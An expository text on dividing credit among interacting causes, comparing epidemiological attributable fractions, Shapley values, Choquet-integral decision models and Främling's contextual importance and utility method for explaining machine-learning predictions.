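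Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that can cause intellectual disability, has the structure of an AND. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019) explain in *Educational note* that the relevant genes and a diet high in the amino acid phenylalanine are each necessary and together sufficient. Each factor is therefore responsible for 100 per cent of cases. Although the treatment is a change of diet, people think of the disease as genetic because almost everyone eats the diet and few people have the genes, so the genes explain nearly all the variation in the population.

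Shapley values would reproduce this impression if the baseline were the general population. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the genes and 99 per cent of people eat the diet, independently. An affected person's attributions are then about 0.995 for the genes and 0.005 for the diet. If the baseline is instead a person with neither the genes nor the diet, each attribution is 1/2. Both sets of attributions are complete, but a doctor who took 0.005 as a measure of how much a change of diet could achieve would overlook the one treatment that works.

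Some researchers want shares that add up, and epidemiology has an averaging method for this, which *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors* credits to Eide and Gefeller. The method removes the exposures one after another, records how many more cases each removal prevents, and averages the results over all possible orders. Shapley values are calculated the same way. For many exposures, *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* suggests sampling at least 1,000 orders.

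In the cancer example, removing smoking first prevents 75 per cent of the cases, and removing alcohol afterwards prevents another 17 per cent. In the opposite order, alcohol accounts for 67 per cent and smoking for 25 per cent. The averages are 50 per cent for smoking and 42 per cent for alcohol, which sum to the 92 per cent prevented by removing both. These averages are a fair way to divide the credit for a joint programme, but they would be a poor forecast for a campaign against smoking alone, which could prevent 75 per cent of the cases if it succeeded completely.

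Another solution gives the joint term its own entry instead of splitting it. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes "causal pie weights", which measure the contributions of different classes of causal mechanism and total 100 per cent. If neither exposure ever protects anyone, and no one is susceptible both to smoking alone and to alcohol alone, the cancer rates divide into 8 per cent background cases, 25 per cent due to smoking only, 17 per cent due to alcohol only and 50 per cent that needed both.

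A total that differs from the joint effect isn't always a sign of interaction. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which no one has both exposures, yet the two attributable fractions, 0.167 and 0.375, add up to more than the overall fraction of about 0.44. This is because the formula for each fraction leaves the other exposure's extra cases out of the total. Dividing each exposure's extra cases by the total number of cases gives 0.111 and 0.333, which do sum to the overall fraction.

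The opposite error is also possible, because effects can add up exactly in a group where nobody's response is additive. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, imagine a cohort of two people. One falls ill after either of two exposures (OR), and the other only after both (AND). The risk is 50 per cent with either exposure alone and 100 per cent with both. The effects sum exactly because the joint terms, −1 for the first person and +1 for the second, cancel. Two people who each respond to a different exposure, with no interaction, would produce the same figures.

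Medical researchers still use Shapley values for combined conditions, and here too the values may sum to something other than the effect of main interest. *Metabolic syndrome and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD* divides an estimated effect among five components of metabolic syndrome, such as raised blood pressure and central obesity. The study mainly compares people who have at least three components with people who have fewer, but the Shapley values sum to the contrast between having all five and not having all five. According to the study, no defined rescaling connects the two. None of the five values differed significantly from zero.

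## Multi-criteria decisions scored by the weakest criterion or by a Choquet integral

Multi-criteria decision analysis helps people score and rank options on several criteria, such as the cost and performance of a radar system. Analysts interview a decision maker, fit a formula to that person's preferences and use it to recommend an option. Many of these formulas are weighted sums, for which attributions are exact, but analysts often find that a weighted sum doesn't fit the person's preferences.

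Grabisch and Labreuche (2010), in *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals*, use three options to show why a weighted sum cannot represent some preferences. The options could be applicants to a school that tests maths and language. One applicant has 0.4 in both subjects, another has 1 in maths and 0 in language, and a third has 0 in maths and 1 in language. The school considers the two lopsided applicants equally good and prefers the balanced one. A weighted sum can only score the lopsided applicants equally if both subjects have the same weight, w. The lopsided applicants then score w and the balanced one scores 0.8w, so no weighted sum ranks the balanced applicant first.

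Taking the square root of each mark before adding would fix this case, and the model would still be additive. But an additive model requires that when two options have the same marks on some criteria, those shared marks never affect which option the decision maker prefers. Grabisch and Labreuche (2019), in *Interpretation of multicriteria decision making models with interacting criteria*, describe this condition as "rarely met in practice". Two criteria may reinforce each other, as when a buyer has little use for a fast boat with a short range. They may also duplicate each other, so that doing well on one makes the other less important. A criterion may also act as a veto. Buyers of complex industrial systems, for example, won't accept poor performance in return for a low cost.

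### The minimum and the maximum

A school that allows no compensation between subjects could use the lower of the two marks as the overall score. An applicant with 0.9 in maths and 0.4 in language then gets min(0.9, 0.4) = 0.4. If the baseline is 0 in both subjects, either mark alone gives a score of 0, and both together give 0.4. Whichever mark is added second is credited with the full 0.4, so averaging over the two orders gives each mark a Shapley value of 0.2. A higher maths mark would not change the score, while any gain in language would raise it by the same amount until language reached 0.9. An applicant who saw only the equal Shapley values might therefore work on both subjects when only language would help.

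Now let the baseline be 0.5 in both subjects, perhaps because that is the pass mark. The score starts at 0.5. Adding the maths mark leaves it unchanged and adding the language mark lowers it by 0.1, in either order. The Shapley values are therefore 0 for maths and −0.1 for language, which correctly shows that language is the subject holding the applicant back.

Both pairs of values are complete and differ because of the baseline, so the requirement to sum can't be the only reason that the first pair misleads. Dropping that requirement but keeping the zero baseline wouldn't help. The leave-one-out scores would be 0.4 for each subject, because resetting either mark to 0 brings the overall score to 0.

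A school that wants excellence in any one subject could use the higher mark instead. The table gives the Shapley values for the same applicant under both rules.

| Baseline in both subjects | Minimum: maths, language | Maximum: maths, language |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0, −0.1 | 0.4, 0 |
| 1 | −0.05, −0.55 | −0.05, −0.05 |

The zero-baseline values follow from those for AND and OR. The minimum reaches a given level only if both marks do, so it is an AND at every level, and the two subjects share the 0.4 equally. The maximum is an OR at every level. Up to 0.4, either mark is enough, so each subject gets 0.2. Between 0.4 and 0.9, only the maths mark is high enough, so maths also gets the remaining 0.5.

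Language gets 0.2 from the zero baseline under both rules. As with AND and OR, you can't tell from that score whether the applicant needed the language mark.

Labreuche, in *Interpretability methods in AI and a comparison with sensitivity analysis*, uses the minimum at (0.2, 0.8) to show how much the reference level matters. From a reference of (0, 0), each input gets 0.1, and the shares would be equal whatever the two values were. Labreuche calls this a drowning effect. From a reference of (1, 1), the minimum falls by 0.8, with 0.7 attributed to the weak input and 0.1 to the strong one. A reference of all ones works well for the minimum, but it hides the difference between the subjects under the maximum, as the last row of the table shows.

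The zero baseline isn't wrong in itself. An applicant who started from nothing did need both marks to reach 0.4, and equal shares are a fair record of that. They just don't answer the question of what to improve. Grabisch and Labreuche describe a separate index for that question. It raises the marks in a chosen group of subjects A towards 1 at the same relative pace and averages the gain in the overall score F along the way:

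ω(A) = ∫₀¹ [F(marks in A moved a fraction τ of the way to 1, the rest unchanged) − F(x)] dτ.

Under the minimum, the applicant with 0.9 in maths and 0.4 in language has an index of 0 for maths, about 0.29 for language and 0.30 for both together. For an applicant with 0.4 in both subjects, the index is 0 for each subject and 0.30 for the pair, because improving one subject alone does not raise the minimum. The index for a group therefore need not equal the sum of the indices for its members.

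### Capacities and the Choquet integral

Most decision makers allow some compensation between criteria. Analysts model this by assigning a weight to every group of criteria, including groups of one. These weights form a capacity, μ, if the empty group has weight 0, the full group has weight 1, and adding a criterion to a group never lowers its weight. The weight of a group is the overall score of an option that is perfect on the criteria in the group and completely unsatisfactory on the others.

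The Choquet integral extends these weights to options with intermediate marks. Sort the marks from lowest to highest, x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎, and let x₍₀₎ be 0. Then

C(x) = Σᵢ [x₍ᵢ₎ − x₍ᵢ₋₁₎] × μ(criteria ranked i to n).

The Choquet integral takes the scores from lowest to highest and multiplies each increase by the weight of the group of criteria that score at least that high. Suppose the weights are μ({maths}) = 0.2, μ({language}) = 0.3 and μ(both) = 1, and an applicant has 0.8 in maths and 0.5 in language. Both marks are at least 0.5, so the first 0.5 contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Only the maths mark is higher, so the remaining 0.3 contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The total score is 0.56.

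With two criteria, the Choquet integral is the minimum if each criterion alone has weight 0, the maximum if each alone has weight 1, and a weighted sum if these two weights add up to 1. *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales* (2008) shows that the integral is the only formula that follows from preferences with interacting criteria and a few intuitive conditions.

The same score can be written as

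C = 0.2 × maths + 0.3 × language + 0.5 × min(maths, language).

The coefficients are the Harsanyi dividends of the capacity, and the last one is 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. For this applicant, the three terms are 0.16, 0.15 and 0.25. The Shapley value with a zero baseline splits the last term equally between the two subjects, so maths gets 0.285 and language gets 0.275.

Maths ranks slightly higher, but a 0.1 increase in maths would raise the score by 0.02, compared with 0.08 for the same increase in language. Language ranks higher under contextual importance, the subject of the next section.

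MYRIAD, a decision tool from the defence company Thales, keeps the total without dividing the joint term. Grabisch and Labreuche describe its pie chart, which has one segment for each term of the formula. Each segment's width shows the term's weight, and the software fills the segment in proportion to the term's value. In this example, the filled areas would be 0.16 for maths, 0.15 for language and 0.25 for the weaker of the two, which sum to 0.56. The chart would show that almost half of the score depends on both subjects.

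### Importance and interaction in the whole model

Analysts also apply the Shapley formula to the capacity, to describe the model instead of a single score. Maths then gets ½ × 0.2 + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.45, and language gets 0.55. *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (2016) notes that the literature interprets these indices as the relative importance of the criteria. Analysts can also use the indices to build the model. If the decision maker says that language matters more than maths, the analyst can require the capacity to give language the higher index.

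Grabisch and Labreuche credit Jean-Luc Marichal with proving that the importance index is an average weight. The Choquet integral behaves like a weighted sum as long as the marks stay in the same order. Here maths has a weight of 0.2 when it is the higher mark and 0.7 when it is the lower one. Over all possible pairs of marks, the two orders are equally common, so the average weight of maths is 0.45.

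A separate interaction index measures how far two criteria i and j depart from additivity. It is a weighted average, over all groups A of the other criteria, of

μ(A ∪ {i, j}) − μ(A ∪ {i}) − μ(A ∪ {j}) + μ(A).

With only two criteria, A must be empty, so the index equals the joint dividend of 0.5. A positive index means the criteria complement each other, and a negative one means they can substitute for each other. The weight of maths rises by the same 0.5, from 0.2 to 0.7, when language changes from the lower mark to the higher one.

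The interaction index distinguishes AND from OR, which the Shapley value does not. The minimum (AND), the maximum (OR) and the plain average all give each of two criteria an importance index of ½, but their interaction indices are 1, −1 and 0.

Marichal also proposed degrees of veto and favour, which resemble graded versions of necessity and sufficiency. A criterion has a veto degree of 1 if a mark of 0 on it forces the overall score to 0, and a favour degree of 1 if a perfect mark on it guarantees a perfect score. The veto degrees don't have to sum to 1 across criteria, and neither do the favour degrees. In the example, maths has a veto degree of 0.7 and a favour degree of 0.2, while language has 0.8 and 0.3.

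*Explaining Multi-Criteria Decision Aiding Models with an Extended Shapley Value* (Labreuche and Fossier, 2018) shows that a criterion's importance index equals its attribution when the best possible option is compared with the worst. The indices of 0.45 and 0.55 therefore explain the difference between full marks and zero marks, rather than a particular applicant's score. For the applicant with 0.8 and 0.5, the attributions are 0.285 and 0.275, which reverses the order of the subjects.

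Grabisch, Labreuche and Ridaoui (2019), in *On importance indices in multicriteria decision making*, suggest comparing how much a criterion counts in one decision with how much it counts on average. If it counts for less in that decision, the other criteria have weakened it. The comparison must take the marks into account. If the indices were ordinary weights, this applicant would get 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 for maths and 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275 for language. Language does get 0.275, but maths gets 0.075 less than 0.36 because the lower language mark prevents part of the maths mark from counting fully.

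### Explaining the difference between two options

In a talk on explaining such models, Ouerdane (2026) lists regulation, human oversight and users' trust among the reasons for explaining a recommendation. In Labreuche and Fossier's example, the need is more immediate, because an officer on maritime patrol sees a ship's priority level jump and has to decide whether to intercept it.

In their model, the priority depends on three scores between 0 and 1: a mismatch between the ship's identification signal and the radar, suspicion of smuggling, and the ship's ability to escape. The formula is

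priority = [max(mismatch, smuggling) + min(mismatch, escape) + min(smuggling, escape)] / 3.

Suppose all three scores are 0, and then mismatch and escape both rise to 1. The priority rises from 0 to 2/3, and the attributions are 1/2 for mismatch and 1/6 for escape. If the same two scores rise for another ship whose smuggling score is already 1, its priority also rises by 2/3, from 1/3 to 1, but the attributions are 1/6 for mismatch and 1/2 for escape. The mismatch adds less because the ship is already under suspicion, and the ship's ability to escape matters more.

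The importance index is 1/3 for each of the three scores, so it would not have shown the officer this difference. Choosing a baseline is easy here because the officer wants to know why the priority has changed, so the ship's earlier state is the natural reference.

Labreuche and Fossier compare their method with an older one that multiplies each mark by its local weight, the weight it has given the order of the marks. Suppose a school scores applicants by ½ × maths + ½ × min(maths, language). An applicant with 0.3 in maths and 0.9 in language scores 0.3, and another with 1 and 0.9 scores 0.95. Only their maths marks differ, but the older method attributes 0.2 of the gap to maths and 0.45 to language. The Shapley attributions are 0.65 and 0. Both pairs sum to 0.65, so completeness allows the older method's absurd result. The dummy axiom excludes it because the applicants have the same language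 mark.

Local weights do better on the minimum at (0.9, 0.4). From a zero baseline, they attribute 0 to maths and 0.4 to language, which is complete and points to the right subject. But they are unstable. If the language mark stays at 0.40, lowering the maths mark from 0.41 to 0.39 moves the entire attribution from language to maths. Labreuche and Fossier reject the method partly for this reason, since marks are often imprecise. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) argues for a wider choice of complete attributions, including allocations that divide joint dividends unequally.

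### Criteria arranged in a tree

Large models usually group their criteria into a tree. *Explanation with the Winter value* (2022) describes such a tree for a metro line, with 24 elementary criteria grouped by time of day, section of line and aspect of service. An operator who asks why today's service is better than an earlier day's may want an answer for a whole branch, such as peak hours, as well as for single criteria.

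The ordinary Shapley value can give inconsistent answers in a tree. Labreuche illustrates this with min(max(a, b), c), where all three inputs rise from 0 to 1. This has the same structure as the beetle that needed the right temperature and either of two mutations, so a, b and c again get 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. If a simplified display treats max(a, b) as a single input, c becomes one of two inputs to a minimum, and its attribution falls from 2/3 to 1/2 only because the display shows less detail.

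Labreuche and Fossier solve this by averaging only over orders in which the inputs of each branch stay together. The attributions become 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and c gets 1/2 in both displays. In the maritime example, an officer with the full tree and a governor with a simplified one would see the same attribution for any score that appears in both. However, attributions now depend on how the analyst groups the criteria. An analyst who put all three inputs on one level would still get 2/3 for c, even though the function is the same. This matters less when the groups are meaningful to the model's users, as they are on the metro line.

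### The case for keeping the total, and its limits

Labreuche and Fossier require attributions to sum because they want to explain how strongly the decision maker prefers one option to another, as well as which option is better. The difference between the two scores measures that strength. Analysts can build the scale by asking the decision maker about strengths of preference, so the total means something to the reader. In a tree, each branch's attribution must also equal the sum of the attributions below it, so the totals stay the same when the user moves between levels.

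These are good reasons to explain the whole difference, but weaker reasons to divide every joint term among single criteria, because the pie chart also accounts for the whole score without dividing the joint term. Labreuche and Fossier support their index with axioms and worked examples, and leave tests with real users to future work.

The case for a fixed total is even weaker when the aim is to describe a whole model. Grabisch, Labreuche and Ridaoui find "no convincing interpretation" in their field for the rule that importance indices must sum to the value of the top option, since criteria, unlike players in a game, have no payoff to share. They accept that the indices can serve as percentages of the best possible score if a higher mark on a criterion never lowers the overall score. In 2017, Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche had already rejected the Shapley value for models without this property,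 mainly because it requires the indices to sum to a fixed total.

Suppose comfort is 0 in a cold room, 1 at 22 degrees and 0 in a hot room. An index based on the difference in comfort between the hottest and coldest settings would be 0, even though temperature affects comfort. Grabisch and colleagues therefore propose two indices. The signed index adds the changes of +1 and −1 to get 0, which shows that comfort has no overall upward or downward trend. The absolute index ignores the signs and gives 2, which measures how much comfort varies with temperature.

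Labreuche's later paper *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations of Multi-Criteria Decision Aiding Models* (2023) develops explanations that do not divide the score among the criteria, for weighted sums and for trees of Choquet integrals. Suppose the school scores the applicant with 0.9 in maths and 0.4 in language by the minimum, and the pass mark is 0.5. The language mark then guarantees that the applicant fails, whatever the maths mark. This explanation requires a pass mark but no baseline.

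## Contextual importance and utility, a method without the requirement

Contextual importance and utility (CIU), Kary Främling's method, also comes from multi-criteria decision analysis. It gives each input two numbers, one for how much the input could change the output and one for how good its current value is. Neither set of numbers has to sum to the prediction across inputs.

### From decision support to machine learning

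Främling and Graillot (1995), in *Extracting Explanations from Neural Networks*, wanted to use neural networks for decisions such as where to site a project with an environmental impact, but the networks' results came without explanations. Främling developed contextual importance and utility further in a 1996 doctoral thesis, and Främling (2024), in *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python*, traces the idea to a 1992 student thesis.

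The method attracted little attention. According to Främling, Westberg and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values*, no further paper on it appeared until 2019. That year Anjomshoae, Främling and Najjar revived it in *Explanations of Black-Box Model Predictions by Contextual Importance and Utility*. LIME and SHAP had become the standard tools by then, and Främling's papers since 2020 mostly compare CIU with them. Främling still maintains the R package, last published in June 2025.

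### Importance, utility and influence

Contextual importance (CI) is the share of the output's full range that one input can cover while the other inputs keep their present values:

CIᵢ = (maxᵢ − minᵢ) / (MAX − MIN).

Here maxᵢ and minᵢ are the highest and lowest outputs as input i varies, and MAX and MIN are the highest and lowest as all the inputs vary. Contextual utility (CU) is the position of the actual output, f(x), within the range of input i:

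CUᵢ = (f(x) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ).

A CU of 1 means that no other value of the input would give a higher output, and a CU of 0 means that none would give a lower one. For a house buyer, who wants a low price, the scale is reversed.

In the weighted sum of two grades, 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂, the CIs are the weights and the CUs are the grades. With grades of 0.7 and 0.8, the products CI × CU are 0.21 and 0.56, which sum to the output of 0.77. *Explainable AI without Interpretable Model* (Främling, 2020) gives a non-linear example, (√x₁ + x₂²)/2, with x₁ at 0.1 and x₂ at 0.2. Both inputs have a CI of 0.5, but their CUs are 0.316 and 0.04, so the larger input has the lower CU. The products again sum to the output, 0.178, because this model is additive. In any additive model, the products sum to the output's distance from its lowest value, divided by its full range.

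The attributions do not sum to the prediction for the school that uses a Choquet integral, with weights of 0.2 for maths, 0.3 for language and 1 for the two together. The applicant has 0.8 in maths and 0.5 in language.

| | Maths | Language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest score | 0.15, 0.60 | 0.16, 0.86 | |
| CI | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1.15 |
| CU | 0.91 | 0.57 | |
| CI × CU | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
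| CI × (1 − CU) | 0.04 | 0.30 | |

The products total 0.81, but the score is 0.56. The difference of 0.25 is the joint term (half of the weaker mark), which the products include twice.

In the last two rows, CI × CU is the amount the output would lose if the input took its worst value, as a share of the full range. This makes it a leave-one-out score with the worst value as its baseline. CI × (1 − CU) is the amount the output would gain if the input took its best value, which is often what people want to know. CIU expresses these two changes as a size (CI) and a position (CU). This applicant could gain 0.30 by improving in language but only 0.04 by improving in maths, whereas the Shapley value is slightly higher for maths (0.285) than for language (0.275).

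Främling draws both quantities in one bar. The bar's full length is the CI, and its solid part is the fraction given by the CU, so the pale remainder is the possible gain. In one example, a model predicts a probability of 0.61 that an eight-year-old boy on the Titanic survived. His age has a CI of 0.67 and a CU of 0.91, so the least favourable age would reduce the probability to almost zero. The CIs of the six inputs in the printed explanation total 1.55, and the products of CI and CU total 0.84.

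For comparison with SHAP and LIME, Främling also defines contextual influence:

φᵢ = CIᵢ × (CUᵢ − r),

where r is a reference utility between 0 and 1, such as 0.5. For the two grades this gives 0.06 and 0.21, the same as the Shapley values against an average of 0.5. (The 2022 paper prints 0.12 and 0.42 because it multiplies the formula by 2.) In other models the two usually differ. Främling does not require influences to sum, though he notes that one could impose this by normalising them.

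The reference can also be another case. Främling compares a house with a predicted price of $740,222 with one at $568,000 and finds the first basement about 14 per cent better. He concedes that it isn't obvious what 14 per cent means for a basement. Here I would want the numbers to sum to the $172,222 difference, as Labreuche and Fossier require for comparisons between two options, because a buyer can't convert 14 per cent into a part of that difference.

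### Why Främling gives up additive independence

CIU takes its vocabulary from utility theory, where the value of an option is often a weighted sum of utilities, Σ kᵢuᵢ(xᵢ). That form requires additive independence, meaning that a given value of one attribute adds the same amount whatever the other attributes are. Främling argues that CIU can break this condition because explaining an output is a different task from ranking options. Most models that need explaining are non-linear, so both the importance of an input and the usefulness of its value can depend on the other inputs. In Främling's example, outdoor temperature matters a great deal to people who are outside and little to people who are indoors. The usefulness of a particular temperature also depends on clothing, since 20°C is uncomfortable in winter clothes and −20°C is uncomfortable in a T-shirt.

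This is a good argument against fixed weights, but it is weaker against Shapley values, which also change from case to case. Rejecting Shapley values requires arguing that a joint effect shouldn't be divided among the inputs at all, and Främling supports that mainly with examples. He also describes the inputs of OR and exclusive OR as dependent on each other. They can be independent, like two coin flips, and still interact, because the interaction comes from the function.

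### Tests on small functions

The table gives CI and CU for logic functions. The OR and exclusive OR rows are from Främling, and the AND row follows from the same formulas.

| Function and inputs | Output | CI | CU | Sum of CI × CU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive OR at (0, 1) | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Exclusive OR at (1, 1) | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| AND at (1, 1) | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| OR at (0, 1) | 1 | 0, 1 | undefined, 1 | 1 |
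| OR at (1, 1) | 1 | 0, 0 | undefined | 0 |

The method handles exclusive OR well. At (0, 1), flipping either input would change the output to 0, so both inputs correctly get the highest importance and utility. By contrast, the first input's Shapley value was 0 with a zero baseline. CI also distinguishes AND from OR at (1, 1).

Främling's second test uses a step-shaped function of two inputs, like those that rules and decision trees produce. At (0.7, 0.4) the output is 0.6.

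| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| CI | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| CU | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.218 | −0.046 |
| LIME | 0.285 | −0.117 |

The CI and CU imply that x₁ can move the output between 0 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.2 and 1, so only x₂ could raise the output from its current value. The Shapley value of −0.046 for x₂ may be a fair estimate of how x₂ compares with its average effect, but a reader could easily take such a small number to mean that x₂ hardly matters.

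The student with average grades of 0.5 in both courses has CIs of 0.3 and 0.7 but Shapley values of zero, which Främling calls a "null explanation". The zeros come from comparing the student with an average case, which CI doesn't do, and not from the requirement to sum. Contextual influence has no such requirement, yet it is also zero here when r is 0.5. Shapley values measured from a baseline of zeros would be 0.15 and 0.35, which are complete and not zero.

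### Two inputs that are each sufficient

OR at (1, 1) is the hard case for CIU. Changing either input alone leaves the output at 1, so both inputs have a contextual importance of 0, and their contextual utilities are undefined because the formula divides by zero. Like leave-one-out scores, these results wrongly suggest that neither input caused the output.

One reply is to score the two inputs together. The CI formula extends to any group of inputs A within a larger group B:

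CI(A, B) = (max_A − min_A) / (max_B − min_B).

Främling calls a named group of inputs an intermediate concept. Together, the two OR inputs can move the output from 0 to 1, so the pair has a CI of 1. The pair of AND inputs also has a CI of 1, but unlike the OR inputs, each AND input has a CI of 1 by itself. The group and individual scores together therefore distinguish the two functions.

A group's importance need not be the sum of its members' importances. In Främling's test on a network that identifies iris species, petal length had a CI of 0.638 and petal width 0.448 for the predicted species, but the pair had 0.903, less than their sum. Patil and Främling (2023) make the same point about the Titanic model in *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?*, though the group's CI in their example is close to the sum. Two inputs that count relatives on board had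 CIs of 0.256 and 0.244, and the group FAMILY had 0.498.

Groups help only if someone chooses the right ones. Patil and Främling leave the choice to a knowledge engineer, such as an insurance expert who groups a driver's age, income and experience as a customer profile, and write that there is no fixed rule for it. Groups that make sense to a reader may not include all the inputs that can substitute for one another. In an OR of three inputs that are all 1, each input and each pair has a CI of 0, and only the group of three has a CI of 1.

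The zeros are useful as information about the other inputs. When x₂ has a CI of 0, the current value of x₁ is enough to fix the output. More generally, the current values of a set of inputs guarantee the output exactly when the group of all remaining inputs has a CI of 0. For a yes/no function, the CIs of all groups would therefore be enough to identify every abductive and contrastive explanation. But ten inputs form 1,023 groups, and a standard CIU chart shows only single inputs or named groups.

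### Comparisons with LIME and Shapley values

Främling and colleagues compared the three methods on one case each from data sets on iris species, Boston house prices and Titanic survival. They required each explanation to agree with the output, so that a favourable output came with strongly positive total influence, and to match the model's observed behaviour.

CIU and Shapley values gave similar results for the iris and the house. LIME did worse. For the house, it ranked a yes/no input for bordering the Charles River first, which the team judged a clear error. The team also doubted the Shapley values for the boy on the Titanic, because almost all were positive and age seemed to have too much influence.

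The first criterion is a loose form of completeness, which is odd in a defence of a method that abandons completeness. It is also a poor reason to doubt the Shapley values. The predicted probability was 0.61, and the average in Främling's 2024 version of the example was 0.404. With a similar average, the values had to sum to a positive number.

The second criterion favours CIU by design. The team judged observed behaviour by plotting the output against one input at a time, and CI and CU can be read directly from these plots. They call one set of the plots the "CIU ground truth" and acknowledge that each method has a different ground truth. Shapley values average over many combinations of the other inputs, so they can disagree with a one-input plot and still describe the model correctly.

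In the 2023 comparison, Främling measured stability by running each method 50 times on four models: a known linear function, a known non-linear function, and one model each for the Titanic data and the Adult income data. For the two known functions, he chose cases near the average. Contextual influence did not vary for the linear function and barely varied for the other three models. The Shapley and LIME scores varied considerably, and those near zero even changed sign from run to run.

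That is a serious problem for anyone who relies on those packages, but it comes from sampling. Exact Shapley values have no random variation. CIU is stable partly because it always evaluates the two ends of an input's range, where a linear function has its highest and lowest outputs.

The Shapley values in the 2023 table for the Titanic case total 0.754, more than the predicted probability of 0.636. Complete attributions would sum to that probability minus the average probability, which can't be negative, so their total could not exceed 0.636. The figures must be on another scale or contain a large error, so their sizes are poor evidence that Shapley values overemphasise age.

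### A user study

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain*, Knapič, Malhi and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on 60 people without medical training, 20 for each method. The participants judged whether 16 images from inside the digestive tract showed bleeding, first without explanations and then with them. In 12 more cases, they judged whether an explanation was correct.

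| | Correct without explanations (of 16) | Correct with explanations (of 16) | Explanations judged correctly (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 13.95 | 14.15 | 8.85 |
| SHAP | 14.05 | 13.40 | 8.65 |
| CIU | 14.30 | 14.90 | 10.25 |

The CIU group did best on every measure, including the one taken before anyone saw an explanation. No method significantly changed the number of correct diagnoses. In two-sided tests, the only significant difference between CIU and another method on these measures was that the CIU group was better at judging explanations than the LIME group (p = 0.018). That difference would not be significant after a standard correction for the study's seven hypotheses.

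The study provides little evidence about completeness. The CIU and LIME groups saw outlined areas of an image, and the SHAP group saw areas in green and red, so nobody had to interpret scores that did or didn't sum to the prediction. Främling leaves user studies of how people understand the different explanations to future work.

### Extreme values and unrealistic cases

CIU needs the highest and lowest outputs, and for most models it has to search for them. In the current procedure, as Främling describes it, the software tries every combination of categories and every combination of the smallest and largest numerical values. It also adds random values until it reaches a set number of samples, 100 by default, and includes the case itself. This works well for one input whose effect runs in a single direction, but a group of ten numerical inputs already has 1,024 combinations of extreme values.

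Sampling can easily miss a narrow peak in the output. Madhikermi, Malhi and Främling (2021), in *Context-specific sampling method for contextual explanations*, built a data set in which the output jumps only when one input lies between 2,990 and 3,005 and another exceeds 13. Uniform sampling missed the jump until they used 250 samples. If the first input's range is about 4,800 wide, there is only about a one-in-four chance that any of 100 random values will land in that window. Their alternative follows the distribution of the training data and found the jump with 50 samples, but it requires a data set, and Främling claims that not needing one is an advantage of CIU. Including the case being explained among the samples, as the software now does, helps when the case is on the peak but not when it is just beside it.

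Finding the true extremes can cause a different problem, because CI gives a rare value as much weight as a common one. Suppose the inputs in 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂ normally run from 0 to 1, but one x₁ is mistyped as 4. If the software takes its ranges from the data, the CI of x₁ rises from 0.3 to 0.63 and that of x₂ falls from 0.7 to 0.37. Among 1,000 comparison cases, the same error would shift the Shapley value of x₁ by only about 0.001.

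A similar effect occurs in real data without any error. In the Adult data, Främling found that capital gains accounted for 29.9 per cent of average CI but 14.0 per cent of average absolute Shapley value. Few people have a large capital gain, but having one greatly raises the predicted chance of a high income. CI is better for identifying which features could change a prediction, while the Shapley average is better for identifying which features usually make predictions differ.

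Some of the combinations that CIU tries are impossible. The Titanic data include "deck crew" and "restaurant staff" among the values for class, so the search for the boy's range includes a prediction for an eight-year-old member of the deck crew. Främling recognises the danger and suggests removing samples far from the training data. He also argues that unrealistic samples are not a problem for models whose outputs always stay between 0 and 1. That doesn't follow, because a prediction of 0.02 for the eight-year-old crew member is within those bounds but may be meaningless, and it could still set the low end of the boy's range for class.

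Främling points out that LIME and Kernel SHAP also use unrealistic combinations. But the consequences differ, because a Shapley value averages over many combinations, while a maximum or minimum can depend on a single one.

### Whether fidelity follows from having no surrogate model

Unlike LIME, CIU does not fit a simpler surrogate model. Främling concludes that CIU's faithfulness to the original model is "guaranteed", limited only by how accurately the software estimates the highest and lowest outputs.

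The narrow peak shows how demanding this condition is. Even with exact extremes, the guarantee covers only what CI and CU measure. The same can be said of Shapley values, since their formula doesn't need a surrogate either. Kernel SHAP fits one only to calculate them. Främling and colleagues themselves write that enough sampling can guarantee the fidelity of Shapley values to their own ground truth.

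Even when the ranges are exact, CI and CU can also hide large differences between models. Suppose one model returns x and another returns x¹⁰, with x between 0 and 1. At x = 1, the input has a CI of 1 and a CU of 1 in both models. If x falls to 0.9, the first output drops to 0.9 and the second to about 0.35. An applicant with the same two scores under both models would therefore have much less margin for a drop in x under the second.

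## A loan rule with three separate grounds for approval

A lending rule can include conditions that are sufficient alone and conditions that are sufficient only together. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) describes a lender that approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and borrowing for education, or has a credit score over 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. The applicant in the example is 30, wants the loan for education, has a credit score of 750 and keeps 60,000 in the bank. They meet all four conditions and would get the loan on any one of the three grounds.

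The rule's four conditions can be treated as yes/no inputs called credit, bank, age and purpose. Credit and bank are each sufficient for approval, age and purpose are sufficient only together, and no input is necessary.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

For a model f and a case x, a set of inputs S is sufficient if

f(y) = f(x) for every possible case y that has the same values as x on S.

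A sufficient set S is an abductive explanation if removing any one of its members would make it insufficient. The approved applicant has three abductive explanations: {credit}, {bank} and {age, purpose}. The last one counts even though the other two are smaller, because neither age nor purpose is sufficient alone.

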